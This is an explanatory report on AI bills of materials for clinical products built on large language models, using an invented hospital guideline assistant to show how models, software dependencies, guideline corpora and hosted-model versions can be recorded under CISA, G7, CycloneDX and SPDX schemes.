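# AI bills of materials for clinical products built on large language models: models, software dependencies and medical guidelines

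## What an LLM clinical product is made of and who supplies the parts

An AI bill of materials is a structured, machine-readable record of the models, data, software and services in an AI system and how they relate to one another. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), the equivalent record for ordinary software, and the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries call it an "SBOM for AI". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes an SBOM as "a list of ingredients". The *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American healthcare organisations, compares the AI version to a nutrition label.

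Clinical products need an AI bill of materials because their makers build little of them from scratch. A company that sells hospitals a question-answering assistant usually rents or downloads its large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to text it is given. The company builds on open-source software and takes the medical content from the organizations that write clinical guidelines.

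Anyone who sells, buys or supervises such a product therefore needs to know what is in it, where each part came from, and what shows that the whole works. A bill of materials can list the parts and document much of their origin, but showing that the whole works requires other evidence. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that a bill of materials gives visibility into the parts of an AI system but cannot fully capture its behaviour at a particular moment.

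### An invented hospital assistant

In an invented example, a small company assembles and sells an assistant that answers hospital clinicians' questions from national guidelines and the hospital's own protocols. The company is the product maker, the hospital, which uses the assistant, is the deployer, and anyone who provides a part is a supplier. One organisation can hold two of these roles. The hospital is also a supplier because it writes the local protocols that go into the assistant, and the product maker is its customer for those protocols.

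The supplier of a part is often not its creator. For a model, Friedman and Leiserson would record both the organisation that provided it and the one that originally made it. The system in Nananukul and Kejriwal's *ClinicBot* (2026), for example, answers diabetes questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but every request goes through OpenRouter, a separate service that supplies access to models by relaying requests to them. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), hospitals often cannot see the whole supply chain because parts reach them through subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source projects.

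### One question from start to finish

A doctor on a medical ward types into the invented assistant: "Iliofemoral DVT, symptoms for a month. Catheter-directed thrombolysis?" The patient has a clot in the deep veins of the pelvis and thigh, and the doctor is asking about a treatment that delivers a clot-dissolving drug through a thin tube. Ward questions tend to be about this short. The 96 that Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) wrote for a London hospital's guidelines in *SafeLLM* average 9.6 words.

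An LLM on its own would answer from what it retained from training, and nobody could tell which edition of which guideline that was. The invented assistant instead uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a separate collection of documents, the corpus, and then gives the model the relevant passages together with the question. This lets the product maker change the system's knowledge without retraining the model, according to the *retrieval-augmented generation* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

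The corpus must be processed before doctors can query it. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind on guidelines that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes for England. They split 300 guidelines, averaging 9,611 words each, into 10,195 passages, or "chunks", dividing them at headings where possible so that each chunk made sense alone. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the paper's example, "Heart" is closer to "Cardiologist" than to "Neurologist". A vector database stores the embeddings and finds those nearest to a given embedding.

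In the invented assistant the embedding model is open-weight, so the product maker can download it and run it on its own servers. When the doctor's question arrives, this model turns it into a list $q$. The database compares $q$ with the list $c$ of each chunk by multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding up the products:

$$q \cdot c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i c_i$$

Here $n$ is the length of the lists. It is 768 in the embedding model that Booth, Grayson and colleagues chose for a chatbot that searches NIST's publications (*Developing the NCCoE Chatbot*, 2025). Lewis and colleagues scale every list to the same overall magnitude, so that a higher score reflects only closer meaning. In their example, which uses a question much like the doctor's, a passage on catheter-directed thrombolysis from NICE guideline NG158 scores 0.95 and a passage on hormone replacement therapy scores 0.15.

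The comparison only makes sense if the same model produced both lists. A product maker who swaps the embedding model therefore has to process every chunk again. This is one reason a bill of materials records the links between parts as well as the parts themselves.

For the doctor's question, the invented search returns recommendation 1.6.1 of NG158, a paragraph from the hospital's protocol about whom to call, and a drug reference's entry on the clot-dissolving drug. Software combines these with the question and a system prompt, which contains the product maker's standing instructions. The full text sent to the model is called the prompt. Lewis and colleagues' system prompt restricts the model to the NICE text it is given and sets a fixed reply for when that text contains nothing relevant. The system prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) also requires a citation marker with a short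 verbatim quote after each clinical claim. Rewording such instructions can change the answers, so the system prompt counts as a component too.

A gateway library then sends the prompt to the hosted model, an LLM that runs on its vendor's servers. The library is open-source software that lets the product maker call models from many vendors through one interface. The product maker never holds a copy of the model and gets back only text, in this case a draft answer.

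An output filter checks the draft before the doctor sees it. ClinicBot's filter rejects any claim without a citation, requires clinical thresholds in the answer to match the retrieved text exactly, and returns a refusal if the evidence is too thin. Booth and colleagues use the same LLM to write the answer and check it, so a change to that model affects both steps. Exact matching can confirm that a threshold is correct but still miss that the patient falls outside it. A sample answer from Nananukul and Kejriwal classes a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL as prediabetes, although the recommendation behind it gives the range as 100 to 125.

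The invented assistant's answer passes, and the doctor reads that NICE recommends considering the treatment when symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, that this patient is past that limit, and that the vascular team is on call for advice. Each statement links to its source passage. In other designs, the model writes less. In the line-selection method of Ive and colleagues, it returns only line numbers, and ordinary software copies those lines from the guideline.

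### Who supplies each part

| Part | Job in the invented assistant | Supplier in the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Writes the draft answer | An LLM vendor |
| Embedding model | Turns questions and chunks into lists of numbers | The developer that published its weights |
| Gateway library | Sends the prompt to the hosted model | An open-source project |
| Vector database | Stores and searches the embeddings | An open-source project |
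| System prompt and output filter | Instruct the model and check its draft | The product maker |
| National guidelines | Provide the main recommendations | NICE |
| Drug reference | Provides doses and cautions | Pharmaceutical Press |
| Local protocols | Provide the hospital's own procedures and contacts | The hospital |

The medical rows leave out about as much detail as the software rows. NICE allows the use of AI on its content only under a licence, through its own data feed. That feed excludes the British National Formulary, a drug reference, for which NICE refers applicants to Pharmaceutical Press. So even the national part of the corpus comes from two suppliers on separate terms. A guideline can also reach clinicians through another company. A NICE case study describes how Elsevier used the feed to import NICE guidelines into ClinicalKey, its search engine for clinicians.

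Local protocols also depend on higher-level guidance, a dependency that no software tool would find. Ive and colleagues explain that hospitals write these protocols to adapt such guidance to their own workflows and constraints. A protocol for treating clots may therefore be based on a particular edition of a national guideline, and someone at the hospital has to notice when a new edition replaces it.

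### Version, hash and dependency

A version is a label that distinguishes one release of a part from earlier ones. Booth and colleagues give exact versions for some of the software in their chatbot, such as Python 3.12.4 and Ollama 0.3.6 (a tool for running models locally). They name the vector database, Chroma, and the framework that ties the parts together, LlamaIndex, but don't give their versions. Anyone trying to rebuild the chatbot exactly would have to guess which versions of those two to use. Even a full version number may not identify a single file, because a careless producer can release a changed file under the old number.

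A hash deals with that problem. It is a short value that a standard algorithm computes from a file, and any change to the file will, for practical purposes, give a different value. The maker of the invented assistant can compute the hash of its embedding model on the day of testing and again a year later. If the two match, the file is the same, but a match doesn't show that the file was good to begin with. The maker has no file for the hosted model, and in such cases CISA advises recording the hash as unknown rather than leaving the field blank.

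A dependency is a part that another part needs in order to work. The gateway library is a direct dependency of the invented assistant, because the product maker chose it. The library needs other packages, for example to make web requests, and these are transitive dependencies, which nobody at the company chose. Build-time dependencies are tools that the company uses only to make or test the product. A software bill of materials lists components like these with their versions, suppliers and the links between them, and an AI bill of materials adds the models and the data.

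### Five ways a supplied part can fail

An attacker can alter a part at the supplier or on its way to the product maker. Suppose an attacker moves a decimal point in a dosing protocol in the invented assistant's corpus. The assistant then quotes ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds. The output filter doesn't catch the error because it checks the answer against the altered passage, and the numbers match.

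Parts also change without ill intent and without notice. The vendor might update the hosted model without changing its name, and the new release might write slightly shorter answers. In the invented assistant, the shorter answers leave out NICE's condition that the patient have a low risk of bleeding, and a doctor refers someone with a recent stomach bleed for thrombolysis. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants vendor contracts to require advance notice of changes. Such notice would have given the product maker a reason to test the new release, though it would not have restored the missing words.

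The withdrawal of a hosted model is easier to notice than the withdrawal of guidance. If the vendor retires the model, the invented assistant stops answering, the night doctor goes back to searching long PDFs, and treatment starts late. NICE's guide for developers (2018) explains that its feed can return the code "410 Gone" for an item that is no longer available. The product maker's software has to act on that code, or the old copy stays in the corpus and keeps turning up in answers.

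An outdated guideline is harder to catch, because the file has not changed and its hash still matches. NICE usually expects licence holders to refresh most stored content at least every seven days, but no feed updates the hospital's own pages. If a national guideline stops recommending a drug as first choice for an infection while the local protocol still names it, the invented assistant could recommend the old drug with an accurate citation, and the infection might not respond. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns of a similar fault in models trained before a guideline changed. With retrieval, the outdated text is in the corpus, where the product maker can correct it without retraining a model.

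A part can also be intact, current and available but wrongly described. Model names often cause confusion because, as Friedman and Leiserson note, organisations reuse them, shorten them and refer to them inconsistently. Documents can also be mislabelled. If someone at the hospital uploads a children's dosing protocol with the label "adult", the invented assistant will offer doses that are too low for adult patients. The hash and version number would both be correct, so someone who knows the medicine would have to open the document to find the error.

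## What an AI bill of materials should list

An AI bill of materials identifies the parts of one release of one product, precisely enough for a reader to check whether it contains a particular model, library or guideline. Other documents cover some of the same information, and a hospital that buys the invented assistant could easily mistake one of them for the complete record.

An AI bill of materials most closely resembles a software bill of materials (SBOM). For the invented assistant, an SBOM would list the gateway library and the packages it depends on, but it could leave out the guidelines because CISA allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code. A model card is a developer's description of a single model, usually a web page that covers its training, test results and known weaknesses. A dataset datasheet, or data card, describes a collection of data, including who gathered it and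 why. Neither one shows which products use the model or the data. A hospital's inventory of AI tools would list the assistant, perhaps with an owner and a risk rating, but not what the assistant contains.

A bill of materials can link to a model card or datasheet instead of copying it. Friedman and Leiserson give such documents a separate field, since software may be unable to read them directly. People in the field still disagree about whether the AI parts need a separate bill of materials. Sajeeb Lohani of the security company Bugcrowd would put AI software dependencies in the ordinary SBOM, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*. Friedman and Leiserson accept one file or two, provided the full SBOM is included. For a hospital, the choice matters little as long as both files describe the same release.

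### How the lists developed

The first official list covered ordinary software. A US federal agency published these minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) in July 2021, after an executive order that May, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The CycloneDX project says its file format for bills of materials became the first specification to support AI with version 1.5 in June 2023.

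In *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits asked for a much fuller record, including how developers label and transform their data, build the model and secure the data pipeline. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how developers created an open specification and checked it against six industry use cases, interviews with practitioners, an industrial case study, and laws and standards such as the EU AI Act.

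In their shared vision of June 2025, the G7 agencies proposed broad groups of information for an SBOM for AI. Experts from the agencies worked on what belonged in each group from August 2025 to February 2026, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group released the resulting minimum elements in May 2026. The elements are voluntary, and they add to the general elements for software because an AI system is also a software system. The French agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as AI develops, according to its notice of 13 May, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

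On 29 July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced the general list from 2021. The new list has 17 data fields, eight about each component and nine about the SBOM itself, and six practices for producing and sharing the SBOM. Ten of the fields are new, including the hash and the licence. The 2021 list covered only top-level dependencies, so an SBOM for the gateway library could stop at the packages that the library calls directly. The 2026 list also covers transitive dependencies. If a field is empty, the SBOM's author should now state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld.

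The July update adds no elements specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 list. The maker of the invented assistant therefore needs the general list for every piece of software and the G7 list for everything else.

The one binding rule for medicine is a US law that, according to Morgan Lewis, has since March 2023 required companies to provide an SBOM when they seek clearance or approval for a "cyber device", roughly a medical device with software that can connect to the internet. The SBOM must cover commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components, but the law does not require the G7 elements. The Food and Drug Administration may refuse to accept a submission if its SBOM is deficient. The law applies to a product like the invented assistant only if that product counts as a device.

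### The seven G7 clusters

The G7 group sorts its elements into seven clusters. Friedman and Leiserson count 48 elements, but the lists in the G7 document add up to 50.

| Cluster | Elements | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Author, version, data format name, data format version, author signature, tool name, tool version, generation context, timestamp, dependency relationship | Check who made the record, when, and whether anyone has altered it |
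| System (9) | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input/output properties, intended application area | See what the product contains and where users' text goes |
| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input-output properties, training properties, licence, external references | Identify each model and trace it to earlier models |
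| Datasets (10) | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence | Find out where data came from and what restrictions apply |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software, hardware | Find what the product needs in order to run |
| Security (4) | Controls, compliance, cybersecurity policy information, vulnerability referencing | See which protections the producer reports and look up known flaws |
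| Performance indicators (2) | Security metrics, operational performance | Compare robustness and reliability |

Nine of the ten metadata elements match the nine fields that CISA wants about the SBOM itself. They become useful once the record leaves the product maker. A hospital with two bills of materials for the invented assistant can use the version and timestamp to tell which is newer, and the signature to check that neither was edited on the way. The tenth element, the dependency relationship, is broader than CISA's equivalent. CISA counts a part as a dependency if another part needs it to operate. The G7 group also counts a part if another was largely derived from it.

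The system cluster will interest a hospital's privacy team. Its data flow element would show the doctor's question going from the hospital to the model vendor's servers, and its data usage element covers whether anyone logs the question or uses it to improve a model. The element for intended application area is vaguer. The G7 group's examples include "medical/healthcare" and "finance", so the maker could fill it in without mentioning that the assistant is for adult inpatients only.

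Suppose researchers find a hidden flaw in a popular open-weight model, and the invented assistant's embedding model is a copy that another developer fine-tuned (trained further) and renamed. Searching the product's list of models for the flawed model's name would find nothing. The copy's lineage would reveal the connection, but the G7 group puts lineage inside the model description, together with capabilities, limitations and software dependencies. A person could find it there, but a program that scans hundreds of records might miss it. This is a reason to prefer the separate lineage field that Friedman and Leiserson propose.

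The two official lists also differ on how many producers a model can have. CISA asks for exactly one organisation per component, while the G7 group allows several, since one company may do the initial training and another the fine-tuning. The G7 list has no element for a supplier that is not a producer, so a record for ClinicBot could name OpenAI as the producer of GPT-4o but could include OpenRouter, which relays the requests, only in the description of the data flow.

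Much of the dataset cluster will be blank for a hosted model, because many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret, as Friedman and Leiserson point out. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the fields and record what is missing, because a visible gap may push suppliers towards disclosure.

The infrastructure cluster overlaps with the system cluster. The G7 group places "all software dependencies and frameworks" in the system cluster, then gives third-party libraries and frameworks as examples of infrastructure software. One company might list a gateway library under system and another might list it under infrastructure, so a hospital checking many products for a vulnerable library has to search both clusters. For hardware, the group includes only a link to a separate hardware bill of materials.

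The security cluster includes links to known vulnerabilities and to the producer's security.txt file, which tells researchers how to report a flaw. The G7 group warns that the record gives little protection unless it feeds other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. The performance cluster's examples are robustness against manipulation, uptime, response time and similar measures. A hospital could not learn from these how often the invented assistant's answers are right.

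### How CycloneDX and SPDX hold the list

The G7 elements set out what to record, and a data format determines how to record it so that one company's software can read another's file. CISA finds two formats in wide use, CycloneDX and System Package Data Exchange (SPDX).

CycloneDX and SPDX are both changing. CycloneDX 1.7 came out in October 2025, and Ecma International made it a formal standard that December with its *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). CycloneDX planned to release version 2.0 in fall 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December. SPDX lists 3.0 as its current version. In January, SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate for 3.1, which adds safety, services and hardware, but its features may still change.

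The published ISO edition of SPDX dates from 2021, before SPDX had a way to describe AI models. ISO's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0*, which will replace it, is still a draft. A hospital contract that asks for "SPDX to the ISO standard" would therefore refer to the 2021 edition, so naming the version is safer.

In CycloneDX, a model, library or configuration is a component. An outside interface that the software calls is a service, listed with its address, authentication requirements and direction of data flow. The invented assistant's hosted model fits well as a service. A separate section links components and services to their dependencies. CycloneDX also lets an author mark a group of entries as complete, incomplete or unknown, and attach citations that show who contributed each piece of information. Citations would help with the invented assistant, because its record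 mixes the vendor's statements with the company's own measurements.

This fragment describes the invented embedding model. The names are made up, and the hash is shortened.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "embedding-model",
      "supplier": { "name": "Example Embedding Lab" },
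      "name": "example-embed",
      "version": "2.1.0",
      "hashes": [
        { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e...b09d" }
      ],
      "licenses": [
        { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "search-index", "dependsOn": ["embedding-model"] }
  ]
}
```

Ecma International requires the first two fields in every CycloneDX file. The last block links the search index to the embedding model, so anyone who replaces the model can see that the index needs rebuilding. The index would have its own entry in the full record.

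SPDX 3 records each link as a separate entry with a starting point, an end point and a type. It describes a model as an "AI package", and SPDX's *AI* requires every AI package to have exactly one relationship to the licence that the author has concluded applies. SPDX also has fields for a dataset's type, size and noise, and for how it was collected and prepared. The invented assistant's corpus could go in a dataset entry, although the noise field is an odd fit for a guideline.

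The SPDX AI Working Group gives a minimal example for a program that classifies the sentiment of a text. The example lists the program's version, download location, energy use and accuracy score of about 0.47. SPDX can therefore record the kind of result that the G7 performance cluster leaves out. It fits hosted models less well, because their customers have nothing to download and nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists a download location among the required fields.

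### The invented assistant, part by part

The table below covers the whole invented product. The last column compares the entries with the G7 elements only, and the product maker can add other fields.

| Component | What to record | Matching G7 elements | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Vendor, exact version, address called, date of last known change | Model name, version, producer and timestamp; system data flow | A hash, which the maker has to mark as unknown; a supplier element |
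| Embedding model | Version, hash, licence, length of its number lists | Model version, hash value, licence and properties | Its role in the product |
| Gateway library | Version, hash, all dependencies | System components or infrastructure software | Nothing, if the general SBOM is complete |
| Vector database | Version, hash, all dependencies | System components or infrastructure software | Nothing, if the general SBOM is complete |
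| Search index | Build date, corpus version, embedding model version, rules for splitting text | System components, which include databases | How and when the maker built it |
| Retrieval settings | Number of passages, minimum score, ranking rules | None | The whole entry |
| System prompt | Text or hash, version, author, approval date | None | The whole entry |
| Output filter | Rules, version, any model that it uses | Security controls | The version and the clinical purpose of each rule |
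| National guidelines | Guideline number, edition, date fetched, licence | Dataset identifier, provenance, hash and licence | Edition, review date, supersession |
| Drug reference | Publisher, release date, licence | Dataset name, provenance, hash and licence | Release date, supersession |
| Local protocols | Owner, version, approver, national edition behind each one | Dataset provenance, hash and dependency relationship | Version, review date, supersession |
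| Whole product | Release, intended users, clinical limits | System name, version and intended application area | Clinical limits |

The only thing the G7 list lacks for describing the embedding model is an element for what the model does in the product. A reader who finds two models in the record therefore has to work out from their descriptions which one is used for search and which one generates text. Friedman and Leiserson considered a "model role" field and postponed it, though they thought a finite list of roles was possible.

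A company could leave its system prompt out and still fill in all 50 elements, although a generous reading of "other software tools and components", one of the G7 group's examples of system components, could include it. The general SBOM doesn't require the prompt either, since a prompt is a text file and CISA makes such files optional. Companies may also want to keep their prompts secret. The maker of the invented assistant could then give a version and a hash and mark the text as withheld. The hospital could not read the prompt but could see when it changed.

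Retrieval settings are easy to overlook because they may be just a few numbers in a configuration file. Suppose the maker of the invented assistant cuts the number of passages it sends to the model from three to two to save money. When the doctor asks about the month-old clot, the model still receives the NICE recommendation and the entry on the clot-dissolving drug, but not the hospital's paragraph about whom to call, so the answer leaves out the vascular team. The models, libraries and documents are unchanged and their hashes still match, so only a record of the settings would show what changed.

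The search index may change with every weekly refresh of the NICE content. CISA wants a new SBOM for each software version or update, but accepts that very frequent deliveries could overwhelm both the producer and the customer of a cloud service. It also allows an SBOM to link to other SBOMs, as long as the recipient can open them all. The maker of the invented assistant could likewise keep a stable main record that links to a separate, dated record of the corpus and index.

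The G7 group lists input and output filters among its security controls. That makes sense for filters that block attacks, but the filter in the invented assistant is meant to catch the model's mistakes. An entry that read "output filter: yes" would arguably satisfy the G7 element, but a pharmacist would still not know whether the filter checks doses.

The corpus of medical guidelines fits the G7 group's elements worst. The group designed the dataset cluster for data used during "the whole life cycle of the model". The cluster's description element covers a dataset's intended use in training, with fine-tuning, benchmarking and "context extension" as examples. The group does not define "context extension", but it presumably covers text that a product adds to the prompt, as retrieval does. The cluster's statistical properties, such as the mean and skewness, suit a table of blood results but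 have no obvious meaning for a protocol on blood clots.

The missing dates matter more. The G7 list includes a version and a timestamp for every model but not for datasets. It also has no element for a guideline's review date or for whether a later edition has replaced it. The product maker could fill in all ten dataset elements correctly for the hospital's outdated infection protocol, and the record still wouldn't show that the protocol was out of date.

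Friedman and Leiserson come closer because they explicitly include data for retrieval and grounding, and ask for a dataset's version or date. Their draft contract wording also requires an inventory of "retrieval resources". But their list, too, has no field to show that an item has been superseded, which is understandable because it was designed for cybersecurity. A scanner can look up any known flaw in an old version of a software library, but a superseded guideline usually has no entry in any vulnerability database.

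### A short list or a long one

Every gap in the table is a reason to lengthen the list, but some people in the field think the G7 list is already too loose. Friedman and Leiserson would start with a shorter one. In their draft legislation, they ask officials to consider 21 fields, 12 for datasets and nine for models, on top of a full SBOM. They want the fields to hold data that suppliers can readily obtain, that different companies would enter in the same way, and that would help someone respond to a security threat.

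They argue that G7 elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended by those standards, and they doubt that an optional list can serve as a minimum. As long as there is no agreed definition of an AI bill of materials, they expect some suppliers to invest too little and others to collect data that does little to help manage risk.

The proposal acknowledges that a dataset's origin, lineage, country and processing history are hard to record consistently. It leaves a model's intended and inappropriate uses, along with its guardrails, for later because these need an agreed vocabulary first. For a hospital, these are some of the most useful details in the record.

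The case for a longer list is that a complete inventory can still omit what a clinician most needs to know. A second version of the invented assistant that could also order scans might use the same models and guidelines as the first, yet an error in it could send a patient for a procedure before a doctor had read the answer. CycloneDX has designed version 2.0 to record such differences. It covers what an AI agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person has to approve, and separately what the delivered system has done. It also offers views of the same record for 82 domains, including medical devices. SPDX 3.0 already has optional fields for autonomy and safety risk, which nd-crane lists.

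The G7 group considered including an element for autonomy. It agreed that the subject was important, because knowing how much a system decides alone would help people judge the damage an attacker could do. But it left the element out, explaining that jurisdictions may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. The same reasoning would apply to clinical limits, which medical regulators in different countries handle under their own rules.

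That is a good reason for seven countries not to impose a common field, but a much weaker one for a single company that sells to one hospital under one regulator. Whether suppliers will fill in a long list also depends on who has to supply the information. An LLM vendor may refuse to describe its training data and cannot know the clinical limits of every product that uses its model. The maker of the invented assistant wrote the system prompt, retrieval settings and filter rules and decided which patients the product is for, so it can provide those entries with little extra work.

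For clinical products, it therefore seems better for outside suppliers to provide a short list and the product maker a longer one. Behaviour is harder to record in a field because it depends on the whole product and can change when any part does. A test result copied into the record could be wrong after the next update. For the invented assistant, the product maker could instead add a plain statement of limits, such as "adult inpatients only; does not place orders", and a link to the test report for that exact release.

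## Recording a model that runs on the vendor's servers

The maker of the invented assistant can judge the hosted model only from its replies and from what the vendor publishes, so it knows much less about the model than about the parts it wrote itself.

### What "the same model" can mean

"GPT-5" is a marketing name for a family of models. An alias is a model name that a customer's software sends with each request, and the vendor can point it at newer releases. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, is meant to refer to one fixed release. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes using an alias instead of a fixed version as a programming fault, because the product's behaviour can then change without any edit to its code.

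A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or refers to a fixed release. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic has used identifiers that contain no date but refer to a fixed release. Abraham and Bucknall report this, yet they list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias elsewhere in the same paper. A product maker could easily make the same mistake, so it should check the vendor's documentation.

A fixed version should mean fixed weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The model's replies also depend on the serving set-up, which includes the hardware, the software that runs the weights, the routing of requests between servers, and any filters or instructions that the vendor adds. Companies often save memory by storing weights less precisely (quantization), which slightly changes the output. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, discloses the precision at which it serves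 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but its competitor Groq does not.

Two customers can call the same version of a model through different services and get different behaviour. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks, so one service could refuse a doctor's question about an overdose that the other answers.

The set-up can also change over time on a single service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives several reasons why a vendor might alter even a fixed version, including faster hardware and new defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.)

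### Fixed versions and retirement dates

Pinning a model means calling a fixed version instead of an alias. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine vendors and seven hosting services to see what customers could find out about versions and changes. All nine vendors offered versioned names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and only two published a list of the versions behind their aliases. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The scores cover public disclosure, so a vendor with careful internal records could still score badly.

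| Vendor or host | How its model names work | What a product maker should record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated versions exist alongside family names | The dated version |
| Anthropic | Aliases move, but identifiers since Claude 4.6 are fixed | The full identifier and the document that says it is fixed |
| Google Vertex AI | The auto-updated alias points to the latest stable model | A specific version instead of the alias |
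| DeepSeek | The name deepseek-chat has moved between releases | The release named in the change log on the day of testing |
| Groq | Requests for older Llama models move to newer ones automatically | The model named in the release notes, and the date of the check |
| Replicate | Each deployment has a hash, and old ones stay available | The hash |

Replicate's hashes let a customer confirm that the model it calls today is identical to the one it tested. This suggests other companies could offer the same check.

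Pinning doesn't guarantee that the vendor's published safety tests apply to the pinned version. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify the dated version behind either name. Anthropic was the only vendor of the nine to name the fixed version it had tested, but some of its figures were the highest scores across several internal versions. No vendor gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the report.

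Vendors also retire pinned versions, and the date can depend on where the customer buys access. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. For one of Cohere's models, the gap was about eleven months. The maker of the invented assistant therefore needs the retirement date for the service it uses.

A model can also become unavailable without a retirement date. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared users could get around the models' safeguards. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of organisations use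 Mythos 5 again but kept its restrictions on Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that customers would regain access the next day.

If the invented assistant had relied on Fable 5, it would have stopped answering for more than two weeks. Anthropic's other models kept working, so the maker could have switched to one it had already tested as a fallback. It would still have needed to compare the two models' terms, because Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. A hospital that has approved how one model handles patient questions may not have approved how another does.

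### Changes that no version number showed

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving set-up worsened replies from several Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how the faults happened and why the company was slow to find them.

Starting on 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers made the fault worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock, the peak was 0.18%. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server would probably reach it again with the next one. One doctor could therefore have kept getting poor answers while a colleague was unaffected.

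A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. To write each token (a word or piece of a word), a model calculates a probability for every possible token and picks one of the most likely. The bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. It appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

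Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. User complaints prompted the investigation, which is a good reason for the maker of the invented assistant to give doctors an easy way to report odd answers. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

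In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to a new default for how much the model reasons, a storage change that discarded earlier reasoning, and a system prompt meant to shorten replies. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other products, but not the API. A company that built on the toolkit could therefore have got worse results than one that called the same model through the API.

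The reported symptoms varied widely because each change reached different users at a different time, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). LeadDev reported that the prompt change limited replies between tool calls to 25 words and that Anthropic reversed it after four days. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre told LeadDev that Anthropic's explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

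Vendors sometimes warn customers sooner but with less detail. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API services while the company was still investigating. The maker of the invented assistant could use a notice like this to decide when to run extra tests, even before anyone knew the cause.

### What to write in the record

The maker of the invented assistant can fill in some of the 13 G7 model elements itself. The maker knows the model's name, the identifier it sends to the vendor, the producer, the licence terms it accepted, and where to find the vendor's documents. It also knows what kinds of input and output the model handles.

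The maker has to rely on the vendor for the model's version, date of last update and description, and for information about its properties and training. Some details, such as the number of parameters (the individual weights), may stay unknown. The hash of the weights will almost always be unknown, in which case there is no hash algorithm to name. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors to enter "unknown" for the version too if the producer doesn't provide one.

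The maker can add other fields to make up for the missing hash. All the entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry for the invented assistant | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version string | example-llm-2026-08-14, pinned | Distinguishes a fixed version from an alias |
| Version string returned | example-llm-2026-08-14 | Reveals a switch that the vendor reports |
| Access route and region | Vendor's own API, UK servers | Filters, faults and retirement dates can differ by route |
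| Settings | Temperature 0.3; reasoning effort medium; 400-token limit | Makes tests repeatable and avoids changing defaults |
| Vendor document and date | Safety report, 14 August 2026; model named only as "Example LLM" | Shows how closely the vendor's tests match the version in use |
| Data retention | 30 days; checked 1 December 2026 | Shows when the hospital's approval needs another look |
| Retirement date on this route | 14 August 2027; checked 1 December 2026 | Leaves time to test a replacement |
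| Hash of weights | Unknown: vendor holds the file | Makes the gap visible |
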